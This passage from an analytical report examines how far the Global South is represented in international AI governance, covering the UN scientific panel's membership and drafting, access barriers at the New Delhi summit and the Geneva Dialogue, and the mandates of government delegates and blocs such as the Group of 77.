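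The other four are Ressa, Maximilian Nickel of Meta, Bilal Mateen of the health organisation PATH, and Awa Bousso Dramé, who runs the company CoastGIS. Kherroubi Garcia's totals add up exactly if two of these four live in the United States and two in Britain. His recount is therefore consistent with the public record, provided Ressa is counted outside the Philippines. She is a professor at Columbia University in New York, but she also co-founded Rappler, a Philippine news organisation, and others might reasonably count her as based in the Philippines.

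The table places the four where he does. "Europe and North America" excludes Mexico, Russia and Türkiye, and the Group of 77 again includes China.

| Members from or in | By the country the UN lists | By where they work |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 3 |
| United States | 2 | 9 |
| Europe and North America | 14 | 23 |
| Group of 77 countries | 19 | 10 |
| Number of countries with a member | 37 | 26 |

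If Ressa and Dramé are counted in their home countries instead, Africa has four members and the Group of 77 has twelve. Europe and North America still have 21 of the forty, so over half the panel works in the North however the doubtful cases are counted.

The Group of 77's share of the panel, the UN's most inclusive body, depends on whether members are counted by nationality or workplace. Nationals of Group of 77 countries make up 48% of the panel, about the same as the group's share of the states that endorsed the declaration at New Delhi, the widest summit. By workplace, the share is 25%, close to the group's 22% in the network of safety institutes, the narrowest of these bodies.

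The eight African members show what lies behind the numbers.

| Member | Listed under | Main post |
|---|---|---|
| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Ethiopia | Microsoft's AI for Good Lab, Kenya |
| Vukosi Marivate | South Africa | University of Pretoria |
| Joyce Nakatumba-Nabende | Uganda | Makerere University, Uganda |
| Tegawendé Bissyandé | Burkina Faso | University of Luxembourg, with a research centre in Burkina Faso |
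| Adji Bousso Dieng | Senegal | Princeton University, United States |
| Mennatallah El-Assady | Egypt | ETH Zurich, Switzerland |
| Rita Orji | Nigeria | Dalhousie University, Canada |
| Awa Bousso Dramé | Cabo Verde | CoastGIS, location not given |

Only two members, Marivate and Nakatumba-Nabende, work mainly for African universities, the same number as Princeton has. Counting members by where they work can also mislead. It adds a member for Kenya, but he is an Ethiopian who works for an American company. Tuka Alhanai counts for the United Arab Emirates in both columns, but she works for New York University's Abu Dhabi campus.

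Less information is available about training. The UN page names the doctoral university of only five of the forty members: Tulane, MIT, Stanford, Oxford and University College London. All are American or British. Two of the five members, Coello Coello of Mexico and Dramé of Cabo Verde, are Southern by at least one definition. Dieng took her doctorate at Columbia and Orji hers in Saskatchewan. People may be more likely to mention a famous university than an obscure one, so this is only weak evidence of where the panel's members studied.

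*The Illusion of Inclusion*, an opinion piece in Envoy by someone who used to work at the International Atomic Energy Agency, goes further than Kherroubi Garcia, claiming that "more than two thirds" of the members come from the Global North or hold a second nationality that links them to it. That would be at least 27 of the 40 members. Twenty-one come from countries outside the Group of 77, so at least six of the other 19 would also need a Northern nationality. That is possible, but the article gives no count and the UN lists only one country for each member. The claim also combines origin with citizenship and leaves out residence. It would be safe as a claim about where members work, since about 30 of them work outside the Group of 77.

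### Who holds the pen

A Southern expert on a panel matters more if they can change the text. The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel differ sharply in how much control their experts have over it.

More than thirty countries and international organisations nominated advisers to comment on drafts of the safety report's 2026 edition. Over a hundred experts contributed in all, but Bengio and a separately recruited team of writers produce the text and have full discretion over its content. Unlike any UN panel member, a nominee from Kenya therefore holds a seat that her government put her forward for. But she can only advise, and the writers can leave out any comment they think is wrong or irrelevant.

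The forty members of the UN panel write its reports themselves. Bengio explained the procedure to the General Assembly in June. Members ranked seven working groups by preference and joined those where they thought they could contribute most. Each group had a volunteer to keep it on schedule, and volunteers from all seven formed a smaller editorial group for urgent decisions. Any member could attend any meeting and read any group's drafts. At the end, each member could approve the report or refuse. The report would record any refusal, but no member could veto the report. No member refused to approve the preliminary report of July 2026.

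On paper, this gives Nakatumba-Nabende as much say over the text as a colleague at Stanford, and far more than an adviser to the safety report has. It is less clear how this works in practice. Much of the extra influence goes to people who volunteer for extra meetings, which members with lighter duties at home can do more easily. Britain asked the co-chairs how panellists and non-panellists had shared the drafting, which suggests that even a well-informed government did not know. Ressa said only that the people who support the panel have "clear and limited roles".

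So the Southern adviser with a mandate lacks the pen, and the Southern author with the pen lacks a mandate.

### What climate science has already tried

Danish notes that commentators have compared the UN panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has summarised climate research for governments since 1988. The IPCC has had decades to deal with complaints about Northern dominance. Governments and observer organisations nominate its authors, and a bureau of scientists elected by governments chooses among the nominees.

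In *Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report*, Corbera and colleagues (2016) traced where contributors to the IPCC's 2014 volume on reducing emissions had studied and worked, and which of them had published together. The North was still over-represented, and American and British institutions dominated the contributors' training. A small number of contributors regularly wrote together, and this group probably had a large influence on how the volume framed its subject. Corbera and colleagues concluded that adding countries may widen the range of views less than people had assumed, because authors from different continents often share the same education and career paths.

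The study covered only one volume and measured careers rather than arguments. Two economists with doctorates from the same department can disagree about almost everything, and one who grew up with power cuts may ask questions that the other would not. Still, the study suggests that the number of nationalities represented can rise while the range of training stays narrow.

The share of IPCC authors from developing countries and economies in transition rose from 37% for the fifth assessment to 44% of those selected for the sixth in 2018. This addresses the complaint about nationality but not the one about training, since a Ghanaian with a London doctorate raises the percentage as much as a Ghanaian with one from Accra. The UN's AI panel began with a higher Southern share than the IPCC reached in 2018, at least by the Group of 77's list, but its figure has the same weakness.

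### Two readings of the gap

On a critical reading, the UN has looked for Southern representatives in the North. Envoy describes something similar in nuclear science, where officials from developing countries sat at the agency's decision-making tables while their countries had too few trained specialists to use their formal authority. When a country's only panel member works abroad, the foreign university that employs her gains the prestige, the contacts and the students who want to work with her. When her term ends in February 2029, laboratories in her home country may have gained no expertise from it. The existing research that the panel must synthesise also comes mostly from well-funded Northern institutions.

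The case for Kherroubi Garcia's more generous reading of migration is stronger than he makes it. Moving is often the only way to become the kind of expert the panel wants, because research money and well-equipped laboratories are abroad. Envoy concedes that whether people return depends largely on conditions they don't control. A residence rule would therefore penalize scientists for their countries' poverty and leave poor countries with fewer experts to choose from. An expert can also work in both places. Bissyandé, for example, has a chair in Luxembourg and leads a publicly housed AI laboratory in Burkina Faso.

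The two readings are partly about different things, what a country gains from having a member and what the member knows, so both can be true of Dieng. But the direction in which members have moved counts against the generous reading as an account of the whole panel. At least six members from Group of 77 countries, and perhaps nine, work outside the group, and no member from outside the group works inside it. This mostly reflects where the jobs are. If the selectors had valued experience of two societies for its own sake, the panel would probably include at least one European or American who had built a career in a city like Dhaka or Lima.

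An expert's current ties to a country probably matter most, but neither nationality nor residence captures them. Someone who left Lagos at eighteen and someone who supervises students there every summer can have the same nationality and country of residence. Joint posts, shared projects and regular work with local data would distinguish them, but the UN's short biographies include these only when the member chose to mention them.

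### What a member can represent

Members serve in a personal capacity, and the United Nations states that the panel "does not represent any single country or group of countries". The same page promises that the panel's design will give "historically underrepresented regions a voice". Both statements can be true only if a region can have a voice without having a representative, and the UN doesn't explain how that would work.

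Governments still associate themselves with panel members from their own countries. At the June briefing Poland said it was "happy and proud" to have a citizen on the panel, and the United Arab Emirates was proud of its "Emirati colleague". Brazil went further, saying that Teresa Ludermir, a professor in Pernambuco, "embodies the broader approach that Brazil has consistently advocated", which comes close to describing her as a delegate. Uganda's speaker, by contrast, asked how the panel would bring in local data and scientific expertise from African countries. Nakatumba-Nabende, who heads the AI centre at Uganda's best-known university, had been a member for four months, but her government evidently did not think her presence answered the question.

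The members also differ in how they describe their role. When IDRC announced the appointments of its three research partners, Nakatumba-Nabende said she would bring "scientific evidence from the Global South", Marivate spoke of sharing experiences and perspectives from across Africa, and Bissyandé promised to bring "the realities and aspirations of our communities". A scientist can supply evidence in a personal capacity, and other scientists can check it. Perspectives are harder to check, but a person can honestly offer them as his own. The aspirations Bissyandé promised to bring belong to other people, who have not been asked whether he has them right. In Saward's terms, he has made a representative claim, probably a sincere and well-informed one, and his communities have no ready way to reply to it.

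A member can therefore legitimately represent a body of knowledge, and can make it harder for colleagues to overlook how AI works in places where they have never lived. This is valuable, but it does not amount to speaking for Ugandans or Burkinabè.

Letting governments choose the members instead would be a mistake, because they could exclude their critics. Ressa told the Assembly that she had received an average of ninety hate messages an hour, and then legal attacks. "My government is no longer trying to jail me now," she said. The Philippine government of those years would have been very unlikely to send her to the UN to advise on disinformation. Many Filipinos may feel that she speaks for them better than any official could, though others surely disagree.

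## Who can attend and who sets the programme

Most people who want a say in an AI forum are neither government delegates nor members of an expert panel. To influence a summit declaration, a researcher at a small digital rights group in Malawi, a low-income country, would have to hear about the meeting in time, get a visa, find money for the fare, understand the language used, get into the right room, get a turn to speak and reach whoever is writing the text. Organisers can make the early steps easier and still exclude her from the drafting.

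The New Delhi summit in February 2026 was the first of the series held in a Southern country and by far the largest. About 600,000 people attended in person, according to *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, a page from the Indian government's e-governance division (NeGD). *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) compares this with over 1,000 participants in Paris and 100 at Bletchley.

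Comparing attendance at the Bletchley and New Delhi summits makes New Delhi look better than it should, because the two were different kinds of event. Bletchley was a closed meeting, whereas Computer Weekly's *India AI Impact Summit begins* describes the Indian summit as "an all-purpose trade show". Devex's *The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit* (2026) estimated the crowd at the main venue at 50,000, many of them looking for jobs or for money for nonprofit projects. The official total averages 100,000 a day over six days, so it probably counts visits rather than people.

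Delegations came from more than 100 countries, but Paris had also drawn participants from more than 100, so most of the extra visitors were presumably Indian. Claire Melamed of the UN Foundation told Devex how much she had enjoyed talking to young Indians building businesses and social projects with AI. Their attendance had some value, but it didn't make the trip any easier for someone from Malawi.

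### Getting to the venue

Participants can get short notice of a meeting. The International Telecommunication Union wrote to governments about the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva on 23 April 2026, about ten weeks before it opened on 6 July (ITU's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance at Palexpo, Geneva, Switzerland* (2026)). Registration stayed open until 25 June, according to CADE's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, but anyone who registered that day and needed a visa had eleven days to get one. The 2027 meetings in New York and Geneva already have dates, which should give participants more time to arrange travel.

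*Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a lack of continuity between summits leaves civil society groups able only to react to each host's plans. The summits have no secretariat and no transparent way of choosing hosts. The four writers work for the Global Network Initiative, which brings together technology companies, human rights groups and others, and the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi. Both organisations ran events around the New Delhi summit.

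IndiaAI's *Plan Your Travel* offered free visas to accredited delegates and electronic visas to holders of ordinary passports from eligible countries. Applicants for the free visa also needed a diplomatic note from their foreign ministry or another competent authority, which a critic of her own government might struggle to get. Published cases of visa refusal are hard to find for either New Delhi or Geneva, but some refusals may have gone unreported.

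Visa problems at other conferences give some idea of the risk. Rappler reported that they kept more than 300 people from attending RightsCon, a digital rights conference, in person in Costa Rica. TimesLIVE (2025) described how Roaa, an activist, was refused a visa for a UN climate meeting in Germany. She gave details of her job, studies and finances, but officials found too little evidence that she would return home, and she lost her appeal. In June 2026 several African and Asian midwifery experts failed to get visas for a congress in Portugal, according to Citizen Digital's *African, Asian experts denied EU visas for major midwives summit* (2026). Moving a meeting to the South does not remove the problem. Costa Rica is a Southern host, and Devex reported that a Nigerian virologist with funding and credentials missed a conference in South Africa because he could not get a visa.

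Entry to the New Delhi summit was free, according to guidance for attendees hosted by Kirori Mal College in Delhi. However, *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (Gupta, 2026) reports that some hotel rooms cost $6,000 a night. GNI and CCG supported the travel of about fifty civil society leaders and academics, most of them from the Global Majority, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Summary of AI Impact Summit Activities*.

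Even with this help, distance and money seem to have shaped who came. GNI and CCG designed their convening on 17 February to give Global Majority experts a platform. Their published regional breakdown covers about 320 of the more than 400 participants. South Asians were the largest group, with 98, but there were more North Americans (71) than Africans (56) or Latin Americans (21).

Meetings in Geneva may be even harder to attend because it is one of the world's most expensive cities, as Alanoca and Okolo point out. In its covering letter about the Dialogue, ITU invited governments to help pay for the event but did not mention help with travel.

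The New Delhi summit overlapped with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, complained at the summit that this kept important participants away. There is some evidence that Lunar New Year did so. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, a newsletter article, quotes a participant who found Chinese participation "almost nonexistent", and names no Chinese leader among those who attended. China still endorsed the declaration, so its government is on the final list of endorsers even though few Chinese people were there to discuss the text. For Ramadan, the only evidence is the overlap in dates, with no figure for how many Muslims stayed at home.

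Language is the hardest barrier to assess. Speakers in New Delhi often discussed local languages, but mostly as something AI products should support. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) lists "language equity" among the priorities of a meeting that followed the Dialogue, but gives no example of language preventing anyone from following or joining a discussion.

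### The day the leaders spoke

DW reported that some sessions on the opening day did not have room for everyone who wanted to attend. Some speakers missed their own panels because of queues and traffic, and delegates told Devex that many of the best conversations took place at private dinners in nearby hotels. Banners at the venue declared that AI stood for "All Inclusive", but staff told Amar K Upadhyay, a disabled visitor quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, that no wheelchairs were available.

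On Thursday 19 February, the organisers closed the accompanying expo to the public. Modi, President Macron of France, UN Secretary-General Guterres and industry leaders were to address the opening ceremony that day, according to the Prime Minister's Office (2026). Panda (2026), in *AI Impact Expo shut to public on Feb 19*, reported that only invited dignitaries, official delegates and accredited media could enter. Upstox (2026) reported a notice that also admitted registered delegates with valid badges. The two reports therefore differ on whether a charity worker with a badge, for example, could have entered.

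People who took part in the summit week say that many were excluded from its main day. Hickok and colleagues write that organisers did not permit civil society to attend. Jeni Tennison, who heads the campaign group Connected by Data, writes in Deccan Herald that most attendees could not get into the day's programme and that it left no time for dialogue or dissent.

IANS's *India AI Expo Summit to remain closed on Feb 19* (2026) gives security as the official reason for the closure and reports that the organisers added a day to the expo to make up for it. Security is a believable reason to admit fewer people when so many heads of state are in one building, but it does not explain why the organisers admitted technology executives and not human rights groups. They made a similar choice for a dinner that Modi hosted for state guests and business leaders. The Tribune's *India AI Impact Summit*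 (2026) reports that conference delegates had to leave the area by 4.30 pm to make way for it.

### Who ran the 793 events

Apar Gupta, founding director of the Indian digital rights group Internet Freedom Foundation, analysed the summit's 793 public events. He found that public bodies helped to organise about 40% of them, and companies and industry associations about 35%. If no event falls into both groups, roughly 200 were organised entirely by others, including universities, charities and foreign organisations.

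The count shows who had the staff, money and official approval to put on events, but much less about what happened at them. Gupta published his analysis the day before the summit opened, so it covers the announced programme. He does not explain how he classified events with several organisers. IT for Change, an Indian NGO, held a discussion with the Australian government on the sidelines of the summit, and an event like that could be classified either way. A ministry can give most of the speaking time at its session to farmers or trade unionists. The count also gives a leaders' plenary the same weight as a workshop for thirty people.

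There is also no obvious benchmark. One might expect public bodies to organise many of the sessions at a government's own summit, and the meetings at Bletchley and Seoul were small and mostly closed, so they are not comparable to a programme of 793 events.

Gupta makes the better point that the most prestigious events were a roundtable for chief executives and a plenary for leaders, while labour leaders, human rights defenders and marginalised groups had no comparable access to heads of state. Nelson raised her complaints on the summit's only all-women panel, which Alanoca and Okolo say was in the last session of the last day, in a distant room. Tennison saw organisers add women to other panels at the last minute.

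The host chose the official programme's three themes and seven tracks, so an NGO that won a slot could run a session but had little say in the overall agenda.

### Did anyone outside government change the declaration?

Besides panels, India's government set up seven working groups and several expert engagement groups, and accredited preparatory events. One of these events, a two-day meeting that Carnegie India organised with the foreign ministry in December 2025, had over 200 participants in closed sessions and more than 1,200 at public ones, in person or online. Civil society groups also held accredited sessions within the main programme. Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments* (2026) complains that engagement with civil society was "woefully absent from the start", which is too sweeping given these groups and events.

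Civil society groups were generally more critical of the summit than African officials were. The African digital policy group CIPESA says in *India AI Impact Summit* that organisers "largely sidelined" African civil society, academics and business leaders. It takes the small number of African endorsements as a sign of poor consultation or of an agenda that did not fit the continent, although a government can decline to sign for many other reasons. The Latin American group Derechos Digitales (2026) also found that civil society had little space in the official event. In ITWeb Africa's *Global South wins hearts at India AI Impact Summit*, however, Maxwell Ababio of Ghana's Data Protection Commission said that "a lot has been learned" and that there was a clear appetite for closer collaboration. Officials like him represented governments, so the restrictions on civil society were not aimed at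 them.

It is harder to tell whether any outside contribution changed the declaration. The governments acknowledge the seven working groups in the text (LatestLY, 2026), but the acknowledgement does not show which sentences, if any, the groups supplied. EU governments had a revised draft before the summit, but it is unclear whether any civil society group saw one.

GNI would be a likely source of such evidence. From March 2025, GNI and CCG pressed the Indian government to include civil society and academics, and they contributed to two of the expert engagement groups. They say this work helped shape companies' voluntary commitments on multilingual AI. They do not claim to have changed the declaration, and they would be very unlikely to omit that from a summary of their achievements. The declaration's closing section, as published on Vikaspedia, does refer to a "multistakeholder approach".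 Lobbying may have contributed to that wording, but it is a stock phrase that a government can include without changing what it does.

Proof would require comparing the successive drafts with the submissions. In *From Delhi to Geneva*, the Global Network Initiative and CCG ask organisers to publish written submissions and explain how they used them. This would also protect hosts from unfair criticism, because a government that did take outside advice currently has little way to show it.

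### Bletchley, Paris and Geneva

The table compares New Delhi with two earlier summits and the UN's Dialogue.

| Forum | Participants | Who could get in | What outsiders could do beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | About 100 | Invited guests | Little |
| Paris, 2025 | Over 1,000 | Mostly invited guests | Join a steering committee or working group |
| New Delhi, 2026 | About 600,000 | The public, except on the leaders' day | Join working and expert groups, hold accredited events |
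| Geneva Dialogue, 2026 | 2,200 | Government delegations and people with an organisation's nomination | Join consultations, send written submissions |

Bletchley admitted the fewest people, but Tennison thinks it came closest to bringing AI's advocates face to face with their critics. A few civil society groups sat at roundtables with ministers and company heads, and she sees their influence in the chair's summary. If she is right, those few groups had more influence than hundreds of panels did in New Delhi. But the summary was only the British chair's account of the discussion, and governments endorsed a separate declaration. The groups also complained that organisers had treated a narrow part of the industry as the main experts. A host with so few places will tend to choose groups it already knows, so a little-known group in Malawi is less likely to be invited.

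The Paris summit added a steering committee with members from several sectors. According to Hickok and colleagues, the committee and its working groups had "variable impact", and access to the main summit remained restricted. Helping to prepare the event therefore did not guarantee admission.

The Geneva Dialogue had the most formal procedure. IT-Online (2026) reported that more than 1,500 written submissions arrived during six months of consultations. The United Nations required NGO, academic and company participants to upload a nomination letter on official letterhead, and did not admit individuals without an organisation. This is a sensible way to screen out unserious applicants, but it also excludes people such as a content moderator in Nairobi with no union or employer willing to nominate her, although she could watch much of the meeting online.

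Southern governments had prominent roles in the advance programme. Ministers from Gabon and from Trinidad and Tobago were each to co-chair one of the first day's two thematic sessions with someone from outside government. CADE's *UN begins organising thematic leadership for AI governance summit* describes this format. All four government representatives on the sessions' panels came from Group of 77 countries: Kenya, Senegal, Algeria and Brazil. Two leaders of Southern civil society organisations also had places, Jamila Venturini of Derechos Digitales and Urvashi Aneja of India's Digital Futures Lab.

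The first day's plenary was less balanced. The United Nations scheduled two hours for governments and one for everyone else, and one of the six speakers listed for the second slot was a Nigerian government minister. The others were the head of the UN's university, the heads of two AI organisations, a Chinese professor and the president of an American business association. None of the six came from a trade union or a human rights group.

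Five civil society coalitions, including GNI and CCG's project, praised the co-chairs but wanted changes before the next session. They write in Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) that the Dialogue underrepresented women and Indigenous Peoples and gave governments and others few chances to talk directly. They ask for help with visas, for civil society to get a fair share of the plenary speaking roles that go to developing countries, and for organisers to confirm speakers explicitly and make any changes to panels at least two weeks ahead. They also want a way for attendees who could not take the floor to contribute, which suggests that some travelled to Geneva and never got to speak.

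### The participation paradox

Hickok and colleagues call the general pattern a "participation paradox", in which civil society groups receive more invitations to speak at summits but still have little part in setting the agenda or making decisions. They argue that the organisers in New Delhi gave civil society space without negotiating the terms, which left the organisers free to take it back, as they did on 19 February.

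The writers' complaint is more credible because their organisations, GNI and CCG, did comparatively well out of the summit. India recognised their meeting as an official satellite event, and the writers concede that the government created real space for civil society. But they have an interest in the remedy, since their organisations run the kind of consultation they want more of.

Hosts probably offer places on panels more readily than places in the drafting largely because panels are easier to add. A host can add a panel without taking anything away from anyone, and each one makes the summit look more open. A place in the drafting is harder to offer because dozens of governments have to accept the same text. As panels multiply, each competes with more events for the same ministers and journalists, so an invitation to speak becomes easier to get and less valuable.

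Technology executives addressed the opening ceremony in New Delhi, although they answer to boards and shareholders and have no public mandate. Governments have a respectable argument for keeping the draft to themselves, since Malawi's minister holds public office, whereas nobody in Malawi may have chosen the researcher. But this argument applies equally to the executives. If organisers can make room for them, lack of a mandate is a poor reason to leave out unelected people who have no company behind them.

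A month before the summit, the AI Now Institute, an American research group, asked whether civil society should take part at all, since campaigns against AI companies are most effective at national and local level. A small organisation that spends a week in New Delhi has less time to work with its own parliament and courts. The institute still saw some value in going, because summits can start debates that their hosts did not plan, as happened at Bletchley, where the official focus on future catastrophes provoked a heated debate about the harms that AI was already causing.

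## Whom government delegates speak for

Malawi's minister of information and communications technology addressed the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026 on behalf of his president, Arthur Peter Mutharika, "and the people of Malawi", according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*). His claim to speak for the president is easy to accept, because the president chose him and can dismiss him. His claim to speak for the people depends on the September 2025 election, in which Malawians returned Mutharika to office. That election connects voters to the minister's speech, but only indirectly, and AI is unlikely to have decided many votes.

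### From the voter to the speech

In a country with elections, voters choose a president or a parliament, and the winners form a cabinet. The cabinet makes a ministry responsible for AI, usually the one for communications or digital affairs. That ministry and the foreign ministry agree on a position and send instructions to diplomats in New York or Geneva, who often negotiate a common text with a bloc of other countries. At each step, people answer to those at the step before, and a delegate can speak for citizens only if this accountability holds at every step.

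Mali's minister spoke first for General Assimi Goïta, who took power through coups in 2020 and 2021, and then for "the transitional government and the people of Mali". He had the same legal right to speak as his Malawian colleague, but Malians had not authorised him to represent them. He may still have represented them substantively, in Pitkin's terms, because he asked for things that many of them may well want, such as AI that works in African languages and national control over data.

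Even in a democracy, a government can endorse a summit declaration without showing it to parliament. A treaty usually goes to the legislature for approval, which gives legislators a chance to debate it. Summit declarations are easy to sign because they are voluntary, but for the same reason governments can skip this step.

Some governments have no AI policy on which to base their delegates' instructions. Chad's minister told the Dialogue that his country lacked a general framework and was still working on a strategy. Such a government has to get its position elsewhere, perhaps from the president's office, a UN agency or a bloc. The Maldives, for example, assessed its readiness for AI together with UNESCO. The South Centre, a Geneva think tank whose members are developing countries, can also supply wording, which is useful to diplomats without instructions. Its *Statement to the First Global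 Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) called AI "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South, and the Group of 77 used almost the same words at the same meeting. It is unclear who borrowed from whom.

Many Global South governments are also short of staff. The Maldivian minister who spoke in Geneva was responsible for homeland security, labour and technology. In April the Group of 77 had told the Dialogue's co-chairs that many of its delegations were "relatively small" and that overlapping meetings would keep them from taking part properly. It also asked the organisers to allow more time for government speeches and not to split them into two parts. The organisers did split them, and on the second afternoon they ran out of time and apologised to the governments that had not yet spoken. Those governments could still email their statements for publication on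 the website.

### Kenya, India and Brazil

Kenyans elect their president, and the National Assembly must approve the cabinet secretaries he nominates. Digital Watch's *Leaders' Plenary* names William Kabogo, the cabinet secretary for information, communications and the digital economy, among the speakers in New Delhi. The G20 Interfaith Forum (2026) reported that Ambassador Philip Thigo, the president's special envoy on technology, spoke at a side event in Geneva. Both men therefore served under an elected president.

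A public mandate for what Kenya does in the forums is harder to find. The government published its national AI strategy in March 2025, four months after the network of safety institutes first met with Kenya as a member. Officials may already have been working on the strategy, but nobody could have checked the decision to join against it. A bill on AI and robotics has been before Kenyan legislators since 2023. It would set up a professional society and introduce licences, and Okolo and Raji credit the text to the Robotics Society of Kenya, not to a ministry. The bill was still pending when they wrote, and critics had faulted its narrow approach and weak enforcement. Abroad, Kenya has concentrated on capacity-building. It initiated an international network for AI capacity-building with Saudi Arabia, according to the Senegalese minister who spoke for that network in Geneva. This foreign policy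 is compatible with the bill's licensing plan but did not grow out of it.

India's position abroad matches its domestic policy more closely. A junior foreign minister spoke for India in Geneva, while most governments on that day's list sent a minister for digital affairs or communications. He cited the national AI strategy and the national governance guidelines, and summarised their philosophy as growth for everyone "without stifling innovation". NITI Aayog, a government think tank, wrote the strategy in 2018. A committee appointed by the IT ministry wrote the guidelines, which came out in November 2025 after the ministry invited public comments on an earlier report. Parliament enacted neither document. The government's consistency helps citizens hold it to its word, but it doesn't show that they agreed to the policy.

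India also has a reputation for speaking for other countries. A South Centre policy brief credits the New Delhi summit with placing developing nations' needs "at the heart of the global AI agenda" and treats the summit's declaration as a list of the Global South's priorities. Only 42 of the Group of 77's 134 members endorsed that declaration. Governments that did not sign may share its priorities, but they did not appoint India to state them.

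Brazil's legislature has done the most on AI. In 2022 the Senate appointed a commission of jurists, which held public hearings and drafted a bill that sorts AI systems by risk. The Senate passed a revised version in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house. Brazilians therefore had a chance to influence the bill through their elected senators. Digital Watch counted Brazil among the more cautious speakers at New Delhi, whose concerns included digital domination and the need for strong governance. That caution is consistent with the Senate's bill, but the executive branch prepares such speeches and need not follow the Senate.

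The delegates of all three countries represent elected governments. But none of these governments needs a parliamentary vote to endorse a summit declaration, and voters who dislike what a delegate says about AI can punish it only by voting against the whole government. The same is true in Germany and Britain, so this weakness isn't specific to the Global South.

### What 134 governments can agree on

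A mission without its own position can adopt a bloc's. A different member speaks for the Group of 77 each year. Iraq's delegation did so when the UN launched the Dialogue in September 2025, and Uruguay's did so throughout 2026. The group works by consensus, which gives each member a say but limits the final text to what no government was willing to block.

The Group of 77 began its July 2026 statement by thanking the organisers and praising the new UN bodies. The preliminary report of the UN's scientific panel, it said, had confirmed what developing countries had long argued, that a few places hold most of the computing power, data and expertise. It then made four requests:

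- permanent support for capacity-building, including for universities and regulators, with technology transfer alongside
- voluntary funding to pay for it
- a Dialogue that leads to partnerships and technical help
- better coordination among UN bodies

The group insisted on "full respect for national sovereignty" and on keeping member states at the centre. It called transparency, accountability, human oversight, safeguards against bias and respect for international law "essential", but said countries need concrete support to put these principles into practice.

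The beneficiaries in most of this are countries rather than people. The group wanted AI that "leaves no country behind" and proposed to judge the Dialogue by whether more developing countries gained access to knowledge, money and technology. Two months earlier, the Group of 77 had used the more familiar UN phrase, "leaves no one behind". The difference matters because a country can catch up while its poorest citizens do not.

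*Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by three legal scholars in EJIL: Talk!, also found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the July statement, which Uruguay's delegation read out for 134 governments. Uruguay's own statement, however, called for AI grounded in international human rights law. The article concluded that the need for a rights-based approach "divides jurisdictions".

The scholars are right about the wording, but the omission is weak evidence of what the group's members believe. On 13 May the Group of 77 had asked for AI that "respects human rights", though when it addressed human rights as a topic, it said only that AI must comply with international law. On 8 May it had expressed concern about the misuse of AI for surveillance and manipulation, and had warned that voluntary approaches were not enough to deal with systemic risks. The July speech included neither point.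 Some members may have objected to them, or the drafters may have had less room, since the May sessions dealt with assigned themes, including human rights, and the July speech had to cover everything.

The members' own speeches support the same conclusion. The ministers of India, Indonesia, Mozambique and Somalia, which all belong to the group, mentioned human rights on the second day in Geneva. India and Indonesia alone have about 1.7 billion people. The scholars found no such reference in the statements of Japan and Türkiye, which are not members. This difference does not show that Japanese people care less about human rights than Somalis do.

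A bloc statement therefore reveals little about the views of the populations represented. It shows which demands all 134 governments could accept, and in July these were mostly demands on richer countries. Governments are more likely to disagree about demands on themselves. Two coalitions of Southern civil society organisations, one with 45 members and the other with 26, asked the same Dialogue for an approach based on human rights (CADE, 2026). No electorate chose these coalitions either, but their request shows that the omission of human rights did not reflect a view shared across the South.

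The Group of 77's position can even conflict with how a member promotes itself. In its spring statements, the group warned that data centres use a lot of energy and water, that AI hardware needs critical minerals, and that the South could bear a disproportionate share of the burden. In Geneva, Chile's minister said her country's renewable electricity, desalination and critical minerals made it a reliable partner. Both positions are legitimate, but it may be unclear which one represents Chileans who live near a mine or a data centre.

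Small states still benefit from the arrangement on balance. The Maldives has about half a million people, and few governments would change a text because its minister asked. They are more likely to listen to a request from more than two-thirds of the UN's members, even if that request states the Maldives' position less precisely.

### Two African texts

African governments have taken common positions through the African Union, a body of 55 states. The Union's Executive Council endorsed the Continental AI Strategy in Ghana in July 2024. The council consists of foreign ministers or other government appointees, so the strategy has a formal mandate from states but no direct one from voters. Okolo and Raji report that dozens of experts from across the continent contributed to the strategy.

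The strategy discusses people more than the Group of 77's July statement does. It sorts risks into four kinds: environmental harm, failures of AI systems such as bias and poor data protection, structural problems such as unemployment and gender inequality, and threats to African values. The last category includes disinformation, the erosion of indigenous knowledge, and damage to human rights and democracy. Okolo and Raji see this as a distinctly African approach, and the environmental category in particular reflects the continent's experience with mining and oil pollution. The strategy is not binding, which may have made it easier for some governments to accept a reference to democracy.

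In April 2025 a larger gathering in Kigali adopted the Africa Declaration on AI. Rwanda's minister told the Dialogue that 49 African countries had adopted it, along with the African Union and Smart Africa, an alliance for digital development. Those countries make up 89% of the Union's members, a much higher share than any AI summit has achieved among UN members. However, Okolo and Raji counted only about 13 African countries with a national AI strategy or a draft of one by July 2025. At least about 36 of the 49 must therefore have endorsed the declaration before they had even a draft national strategy.

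Those governments had no settled domestic policy to defend, which could be read as a break in the chain of representation, but shared drafting is also a sensible way for a small ministry to develop a policy. A continental text can give officials, legislators and journalists at home something to debate before a national policy exists. Whether it does depends on what governments do afterwards. Speakers at the Dialogue complained that many African countries sign treaties and then fail to implement them, according to the G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*.

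Unlike the UN, the African Union suspends governments that seize power in coups, and Mali was under suspension when the Executive Council endorsed the strategy. Suspension upholds the principle that a government needs some authorisation from its people, but it also meant that no government represented Malians at that meeting. In Geneva, they at least had a minister who asked for AI in their languages.

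### The 72 missing votes

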